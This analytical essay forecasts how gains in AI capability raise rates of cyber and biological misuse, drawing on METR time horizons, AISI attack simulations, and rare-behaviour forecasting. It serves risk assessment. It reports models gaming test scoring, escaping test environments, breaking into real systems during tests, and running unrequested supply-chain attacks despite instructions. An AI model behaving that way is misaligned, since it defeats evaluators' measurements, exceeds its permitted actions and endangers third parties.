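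β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. These values come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026. The 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon, so β is 1.386/1.792, or 0.77, and each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 2^0.77, about 1.7. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for other models.

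| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied factor on the odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.7 |

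So one doubling corresponds to roughly 100 points on the CAISI scale. It would raise a 50% chance of success to about 63% and a 5% chance to about 8%.

The factor for Claude Mythos Preview is especially uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If its 50% horizon were 16 hours, the factor would be 1.8. At 55 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval, it would be 1.4. The estimates also depend on the set of tasks. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set, were 289 and 27 minutes, which imply a factor of 1.5. Part of the difference may come from a penalty term in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too shallow, an error METR corrected in March 2026.

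Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, refitted METR's earlier data and found that the slope varied a lot between models. METR later tested several ways of fitting the curve by hiding groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. Giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions. Much of the variation in the last column is therefore probably noise, and a single factor of about 1.7 is a better guess for a new model than the factor implied by its own two horizons.

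### The shape of the curve

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

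This is a problem for estimates of harm because many harmful tasks lie at the other end of the curve, where the model rarely succeeds. By METR's equation with a slope of 0.8, a task that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 5% chance of completing would take a person nearly 40 times the model's horizon, or almost three working months. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any estimate for such a task extends the curve far beyond the data. A few failures on one-minute tasks can change the result.

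Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Assuming a constant factor per doubling is more defensible for long tasks than for tasks of a few minutes.

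The curve also averages over tasks that take people equally long but differ greatly in difficulty for the model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A rise in the average from 50% to 64% can therefore mean that the new model reliably completes some tasks that the old model always failed. For one kind of attack, the chance of success could jump from near zero to near certainty between two models, even though the average rises smoothly. If a model fails a task every time, repeating the attempt also helps much less than one would expect from the average.

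### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the logistic formula above but treats a whole benchmark as a single item. The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

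The effect of an ECI point on the chance of success varies from task to task because the slopes differ. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. By the same formula, a five-point gain multiplies the odds by 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Translating the index into a success rate for a harmful task therefore first requires finding out which of these benchmarks the task resembles.

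### The pace of improvement

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a programmer about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Less than three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, found that the best models' horizon, the length of task they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and combined the new results with the old ones for the earliest models, it found about the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. Progress has been faster lately. Metavert reports that METR's current fit for the period after 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a confidence interval from 104 to 158.

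The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility the reanalysis did not test.

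At 129 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year. If each doubling multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 1.7, the odds grow about 4.5-fold in a year, which would raise a 5% chance to 19% and a 50% chance to 82%. A factor of 1.5 would raise the 5% chance to 14%, and a factor of 1.9 would raise it to 24%. In the break-in case, going from 5% to 6% would take slightly more than a third of a doubling, or about seven weeks.

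The ECI has risen at a compatible rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the current pace of doubling, that would be about 14 points a year. Progress may be faster inside at least one company. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding in November 2026 that the company's models had been gaining 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam notes that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors, so the frontier as a whole may not have sped up that much.

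### Long tasks and cheating

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take people 16 hours or more. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and there are almost none left that the strongest models fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval already runs from about 5 to 61 hours. When METR released the set, it had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

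Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Bova found that when a task takes a person twice as long, running an AI model on it typically costs twice as much. An evaluator on a tight budget is likely to drop the hardest tasks first, although these provide the most information about a strong model.

Some models also cheat, for example by exploiting the way a test is scored. METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR counts cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. With a slope of 0.8, these horizons imply a 27%, 61% and at least 82% chance of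 success, respectively, on a 40-hour task.

Which number is relevant to harm depends on how the model cheated. Finding an answer key is no evidence that a model could break into a company's network, which has no answer key. But counting every such attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model's ability, because it might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. If the model instead gets around the rules by breaking out of its test environment, it uses a skill that an attacker would value.

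### From test tasks to harmful tasks

METR's tasks differ from real crimes, so even a perfect measurement of a model's performance on them would leave uncertainty about its chance of success at a crime. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Converting between fields is also difficult. When only a model's overall benchmark score is available, METR has to assume a slope to estimate a horizon, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns of large errors when the result is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

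The tests also leave out much of what makes attacks fail. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents compete with the model, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. UK AISI / CAISI point out that the 32-step network simulation has no active defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a path designed for the attacker to find. They also switched off the American models' safeguards before testing, so a criminal using the public versions would meet more refusals.

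Other test conditions could make the scores too low. UK AISI / CAISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A government or a rich criminal group could pay for more and assign people to help when the model got stuck.

Data from AI companies suggest a wide gap between benchmarks and real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the slope were 0.8 in both settings, a task with an 80% chance of success according to the benchmark would have only about a 20% chance at OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from whose time is used to measure task length, since an expert who knows the codebase can finish much faster than the outsiders METR hires. Also,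 unlike research staff, who have to do the tasks they are given, many criminals can abandon a difficult target and try an easier one.

If real tasks are harder than test tasks by a constant amount, a gain in ability still multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in an item response model. A forecaster could then correct for the gap by taking the starting success rate from real incidents and only the factor from the benchmark. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields at different absolute levels, which gives this approach some support. But Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, the factor from the benchmark would also be too large, and the step from 5% to 6% would take longer than seven weeks.

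## Harms that require many steps to succeed

Many harms happen only if a series of tasks all succeed. An attacker who wants control of a company's network has to get in, learn the layout, obtain passwords, reach more important machines and so on. A failure at any point can end the attack. A model that gets slightly better at each of these tasks can therefore become much better at the attack as a whole.

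### The product formula

Suppose an attack has n steps, the model has the same chance p of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attack. Then

chance of completing the attack = p^n

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 3% of 32-step attacks. At 95% per step it completes 19%, at 97% it completes 38%, and at 99% it completes 72%. Raising the per-step success rate by 9 percentage points, from 90% to 99%, makes the whole attack 21 times as likely to succeed.

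A small relative rise in p, the chance of completing each step, raises the chance of completing all n steps by about n times as much. If p rises by 0.1% of its value, the chance of completing 32 steps rises by about 3.2%. If p rises by 1% of its value, that chance rises by about 37% rather than 32%, because the gains compound.

When p is close to 1, halving the failure rate per step (1 − p) has roughly the same effect as halving the number of steps, which turns the overall chance of success into its square root. Three halvings would raise a 1% chance of completing every step to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The first halving multiplies the event rate by ten and the last by less than two, so the effect saturates here too.

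The next table applies this to a gain in ability, assuming the gain multiplies the odds of success on every step by 1.7, the estimate above for one doubling of a model's time horizon.

| Chance per step before | Whole attack before | Whole attack after | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 13% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 19% | 38% | 1.9 |
| 97% | 38% | 56% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 72% | 83% | 1.1 |

On a single task, the same gain could never produce a risk ratio above 1.7. But METR's equation applies the factor of 1.7 to tasks of every length, including long tasks with many steps. The equation and the product formula therefore give different results for long attacks, and a forecaster has to choose between them. Taking the factor from ten-hour tasks and then compounding it over 32 steps would count the same gain twice.

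The formula also works when steps have different chances of success, if each chance is measured among attacks that have completed all the earlier steps. Anterola and colleagues define the chances for each phase of an attack this way. Multiplying averages taken across all targets can give a very different answer. Suppose the model passes each step 99% of the time at the half of companies with weak defenses, and 80% of the time at the other half. Its average at the first step is 89.5%, and using that average for all 32 steps gives about a 3% chance of completing an attack (0.895^32). But the model would complete 72% of its attacks on the weak companies and almost none on the strong ones, or 36% overall. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation neglects correlation between stages.

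### Results on The Last Ones

The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), allows a rough test of the formula. The attack involves about 20 machines in four parts of a network and ends with full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Because nobody defends the network and the model starts inside it, a completed run is evidence only about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

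According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. It would be a mistake to read such an average as a probability, since completing half the steps on average doesn't mean finishing half the time. If every step has the same chance p and a run ends at its first failure, the average number of completed steps is

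p + p² + p³ + … + p^32

Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability p, and an attempt ends at the first failure. An average of 16 completed steps then requires p to be about 0.9533, which gives a 22% chance of completing all 32 (0.9533^32). The table compares such predictions with the actual results.

| Model | Average steps | Predicted chance of finishing | Actual completions |
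|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 8% | 0 of 15 (5 with the full token budget) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

All four models finished less often than the formula predicts. No single model's result is very surprising. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 really had a 22% chance of finishing, it would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. The combined results are harder to attribute to chance, because the formula predicts almost ten completions in the 35 runs with the full budget and the models managed four. If the formula were right, a total that low would occur less than 2% of the time, although this figure is rough because the averages come from the same few runs.

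Harder late steps would explain the shortfall. If every run of Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped after 16 steps, the average would be 16 and no run would have finished. Differences between runs would instead raise the completion rate for a given average. If half the runs had finished and half had failed at the first step, the average would also be 16. So models probably stop disproportionately often towards the end, either because the steps are harder or because they run out of tokens. Distinguishing these causes would require more than averages, such as counts of how many runs passed each step.

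The gap between predicted and actual completion rates seems to shrink as models approach the end of the chain. UK AISI / CAISI report that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the formula predicts a completion rate of 80% from that average. The best two results were six and seven completions out of ten.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues list this result next to the April version's average of 22 steps, but the two figures can't be used together to check the formula because they come from different versions. If all steps were equally hard, going from three completions in ten to six would require the failure rate per step to fall from 3.7% to 1.6%, though with so few runs, part of the difference could be luck. Counts for the same model also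 vary between reports, with The Decoder giving GPT-5.5 two completions in ten and AISI's later post giving it three.

### Token budgets and second tries

A failed action doesn't have to end a run on The Last Ones, because the model can try something else until it runs out of tokens. The token budget therefore has a large effect on the score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed the simulation with fewer than 30 million tokens, so the ten runs of Claude Opus 4.5 that stopped at 10 million had almost no chance of finishing. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million.

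AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same pattern on shorter cyber tasks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so they are the first to exceed a fixed budget. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14 hours.

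The product formula helps explain why extra tokens can matter so much in a long attack. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success. Its chance of passing each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. If it could only restart the whole attack, a second attempt would raise that chance to just 7%. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes can therefore complete many more steps than a slightly more accurate model that doesn't.

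As with whole tasks, a second try at a step helps only if the first one failed partly by chance. AISI found that more tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. It also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks.

Defenders can stop an attacker from retrying a failed step. In the same example, if a failed try has a 50% chance of alerting security staff who end the attack, the chance of passing each step falls from 99% to 94.5%, and the chance of completing all 32 falls from 72% to 16%. The results on The Last Ones could overestimate success against a company with competent security staff by a similar margin, even if the staff were no better than the model at any single step.

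### Bottlenecks

When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of finishing can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest one. Suppose an attack has four steps that each succeed 50% of the time and a fifth that succeeds 10% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 0.6% of the time. If an AI model raises the success rate of the first four steps to 90% but doesn't help with the fifth, the attack succeeds 6.6% of the time. Even if the model made the first four steps certain to succeed, the attack would succeed only 10% of the time.

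The fifth step limits the attack's absolute chance of success but not its risk ratio, which is the product of the ratios for the steps, here about 10.5. If the fifth step had succeeded only 1% of the time, the same help would still have made the attack about 10.5 times as likely to succeed, raising its chance from 0.06% to 0.66%. So if AI can't help with the hardest part of a crime, the crime will probably stay uncommon, but AI could still make it more frequent.

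A bottleneck can also hide what a model could do later in the attack. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but it got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computers, so AISI could conclude little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

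Criminals can sometimes get past a step that a model can't do by having a person do it. If a model fails at the same step of a 32-step attack in every run, its score for complete attacks is zero. But someone who can do that step would still get the model's help with the other 31.

New models also don't improve on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If an attack requires one of those tasks, the new model could be less likely to complete the attack, even with a higher average score.

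### Alternative routes

An attacker often has more than one way past a step. If two routes succeed with chances a and b, and the outcomes are independent, then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Anterola and colleagues use this formula for the first stage of a cyberattack, where an attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password or exploit a flaw in the company's software. Suppose the trick works 20% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 5% of the time. An attacker who tries both gets in 24% of the time. If a new model raises the chance of exploiting a flaw to 50%, the attacker gets in 60% of the time, even though the trick, originally the more successful method, works no better than before.

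The Last Ones leaves out how the attacker gets in. If an attacker who is already inside completes the rest of the attack 60% of the time, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 14% to 36% in this example.

The new route also makes some defenses less useful. Before the model, training employees so well that the trick never worked would have cut the chance of a break-in from 24% to 5%. Afterwards, the same training would cut it only from 60% to 50%.

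Assuming that the two routes succeed or fail independently overstates the combined chance if the same companies tend to be careful about everything. A company that trains its employees well is probably also quicker to fix its software, so both routes often fail together. In the extreme case, the attacker does no better with two routes than with the better one alone, and the chance of getting in rises from 20% to 50% instead of from 24% to 60%.

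A step limits an attack only as long as it has no good substitute. A forecaster might multiply the chances of success at each step of one familiar attack, including a step that AI can't improve. This estimate may leave out a different attack that avoids that step.

### Informational and physical stages in biological misuse

Much of the debate about AI and biological weapons is about bottlenecks. Some stages of developing such a weapon are mainly informational, such as finding and understanding published research, and language models help most directly with these. Other stages require physical work in a laboratory.

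One side argues that the physical stages still stop nearly everyone, because laboratory skill comes from practice and no amount of reading replaces equipment and materials. Suppose that a group completes the informational stages 20% of the time and the physical stages 5% of the time, for an overall chance of 1%. A model that raises the informational part to 60% triples the overall chance to 3%, and even perfect information could raise it only to 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

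The counterargument is that the physical barriers are getting weaker. Companies sell more laboratory work as a service, machines do more of it automatically, and a model that helps people understand why an experiment failed can replace some of what they used to learn through practice. If the chance of completing the physical steps also rose from 5% to 10%, the overall chance of success would be 6%, six times the original.

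The two sides disagree mainly about how many physical failures come from missing knowledge that a model could supply. A trial comparing people with and without AI assistance on harmless laboratory work could help answer this, but written tests can't. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their cyber method to biology and concluded that the available evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. The structure of the argument is clear enough, but any percentages used in it deserve little weight.

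### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing harms

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started a related dispute by describing abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerged the same way, tests on current models would give little warning of dangerous abilities in later models.

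Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets 3% of the answers right. At 70% per digit it gets 17% right, and at 90% it gets 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

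This is a good argument about measurement, but the sudden change in complete answers is still real. Many harms work like the five-digit answer. A ransomware gang that fails to lock its victim's files can't charge for unlocking them, and an incomplete weapon may injure nobody. If the harm threshold requires every step to succeed, the event rate depends on the all-or-nothing score. The partial score is more useful for forecasting because it rises first, as it did on The Last Ones.

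Partial success can also do harm. An intruder who gets halfway through a network may steal data or sell the access to someone else. Whether the rate of harm events grows smoothly or suddenly therefore depends partly on whether the harm threshold is set at controlling the whole network or at reading confidential files.

A more recent improvement looks very sudden. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulation, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack path. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A solution cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so money would not have been much of an obstacle.

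A model can go from never succeeding to always succeeding if it gets past a single obstacle that stopped every earlier run, or if it becomes slightly more reliable at each of very many steps. Knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before failing would help distinguish the two. The result also has limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team responded to the attack, and that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services more easily than intended. Human steering might have improved the models' results, but AISI didn't test how much they could help a human attacker.

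### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord extended the idea of equally risky steps to tasks of any length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that a model faces the same risk of a fatal failure for every minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. If h is the horizon and t is the length of the task, then

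chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.80.

METR's measurements don't fit this prediction well. For the six recent models in the earlier table of horizons, the 80% horizon is between 0.10 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 0.23 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) times the 50% horizon. So for a given 50% horizon, models fail at short tasks more often than Ord's formula predicts. Failures on one-minute tasks can flatten METR's curve, which may explain part of the gap.

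Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the failure rates of AI agents "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also cites an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's formula. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower shape means the rate falls over time. Hamilton found shapes of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The models' shapes correspond to horizon ratios between 0.15 and 0.28.

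The choice of curve matters most for tasks far beyond a model's horizon. The next table compares Ord's original formula with a Weibull curve (shape 0.7) and METR's logistic curve (slope 0.8).

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Weibull (shape 0.7) | Logistic (slope 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 16% | 25% |
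| Ten times | 0.1% | 3% | 14% |

The curves are fairly close for short tasks, but differ by a factor of about 140 for tasks ten times the horizon. If the horizon doubles, the chance of completing one of these longer tasks becomes 32 times as large with a constant failure rate, about four times as large on the Weibull curve, and 1.6 times as large on the logistic curve. A constant failure rate therefore implies that long attacks are very rare now but will become common quickly, while the logistic curve implies that they are already more frequent but will increase more slowly.

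*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that horizon data can't show whether the failure rate declines during a task. The rate could be constant within each task but differ between tasks. The long tasks that models complete would then mostly be those with a low failure rate, and the average curve would flatten as if each task got safer with time. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. The weak and strong companies in the earlier example produce the same effect.

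The Last Ones gives some support to the explanation that METR's curve flattens because its tasks differ. Models seem to get stuck more often towards the end of this one long attack, so their failure rate appears to rise rather than decline. Differences between tasks can flatten METR's curve even if the failure rate rises within a single task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proposes running models repeatedly on the same tasks to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate really falls during an attack, an intruder who survives the early steps will probably finish, so the best time for defenders to stop one is near the beginning. If targets differ instead, the same model will get through some networks almost every time and others almost never, so a company learns little about its own risk from the average across networks.

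## How more attempts and more capable actors raise the number of events

An AI model can raise the event rate by enabling more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If the criminals in the break-in case kept their 5% success rate but made 2,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, they would cause 100 break-ins instead of 50. If they still made 1,000 attempts but succeeded 6% of the time, they would cause 60.

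Faster and cheaper models make more attempts possible even when success rates can't rise any further. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed a completed run of AISI's Zero Energy simulation. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. Doing one run at a time without a break, the older model would finish about 200 runs in a year and the newer one about 570. At their median costs per solution, $100,000 would pay for 233 runs with the older model or 595 with the newer one. An attacker would need enough suitable targets to use the extra runs.

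### The chance of at least one event

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the expected number of events is still n × p, and

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a chatbot refuses nearly all requests for dangerous instructions but gives them out once in every 100,000 requests.

| Requests | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
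| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A developer who tests the chatbot with 1,000 requests will probably see no failures, but a million requests from the public will produce about ten. If a new version fails twice as often, the expected number of failures doubles at any number of requests. The chance of at least one failure also roughly doubles at 1,000 requests, but it hardly changes at a million, where it was already close to 100%. For widely used models, the expected number of failures is therefore more informative than the chance of at least one.

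A system can show no failures in testing and still fail many times in use. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, a test of 1,000 requests would still show no failures about 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence, a clean result on that test rules out only rates above about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million requests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure at least once, the developer would have to test about 300,000 requests.

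### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. This reasonably describes an attacker who tries 20 companies with unrelated weaknesses. But suppose an attack always works on the 5% of companies with a particular flaw and never works on the others. Trying it 20 times on the same company then gives only a 5% chance of getting in. The expected number of successful attempts is one in both cases, but in the second case either all 20 attempts succeed or none do.

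Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, so failures can cluster across millions of users. Suppose that one new model in ten has a flaw that makes it give out dangerous instructions once in 10,000 requests, while the other nine never do. The average rate across all ten models is one in 100,000, so a million requests to each would lead to an average of ten events per model. But the flawed model would cause all of them, about 100 in total. Several releases in a row without such an event would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

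Anthropic found a cluster of this kind after its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. The company searched its records for more cases. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a company blog post, puts the number of transcripts searched at roughly 481 million. Anthropic reports that a first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and that Claude's review of those found only the four incidents the company already knew about. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, so the average rate is almost no help in predicting what would happen in another test with the same error.

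Attempts can also influence each other. If the first person to get past a model's safeguards posts the method online, later attempts will succeed more often, and multiplying the number of attempts, n, by the original probability of success, p, will underestimate the number of events.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate risks too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. Most tests record only whether a model's answer to a query was harmful. Jones and colleagues measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A model that refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look safe to a tester who tries the query once. But the query's elicitation probability is 0.1%, so someone who sent it 1,000 times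 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability usually rises as the number of queries grows. To predict how high it will go, Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that flood researchers use to estimate the highest water level in a century from shorter records. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that the distribution of scores has an exponential tail. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

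As an invented example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and under this method it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The method therefore forecasts 10^−2 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for 100,000. The most effective of the 1,000 test queries would work about once in 10,000 tries, but the most effective of 100,000 would probably work about once in ten.

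To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. They then measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to produce a particular harmful sentence in reply to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

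The main method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though many of the true probabilities were so small that an error of this size would make no practical difference. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

The gap was much wider when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, such as 50%. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six with the exponential tail and about 4,500 with the normal distribution, whose thin tail made such queries look far too rare.

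Most of these experiments tracked a single sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set, going from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Widely used models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they haven't tested it. The method relies on only ten scores, so an unusual test set can make the forecast inaccurate. A small test set may also contain no queries from the extreme tail.

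The bigger problem for misuse is the method's assumption that the public's queries resemble the test queries. Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, which can produce queries unlike any in the test. The method also holds the model fixed. It can show what happens when use of a model grows a hundredfold, but a developer would have to measure the elicitation probabilities again for a new model.

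### Attacks that no user requested

AI agents sometimes attempt attacks that nobody asked for, so the number of attempts depends partly on how the models behave. AISI used a simulation to test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

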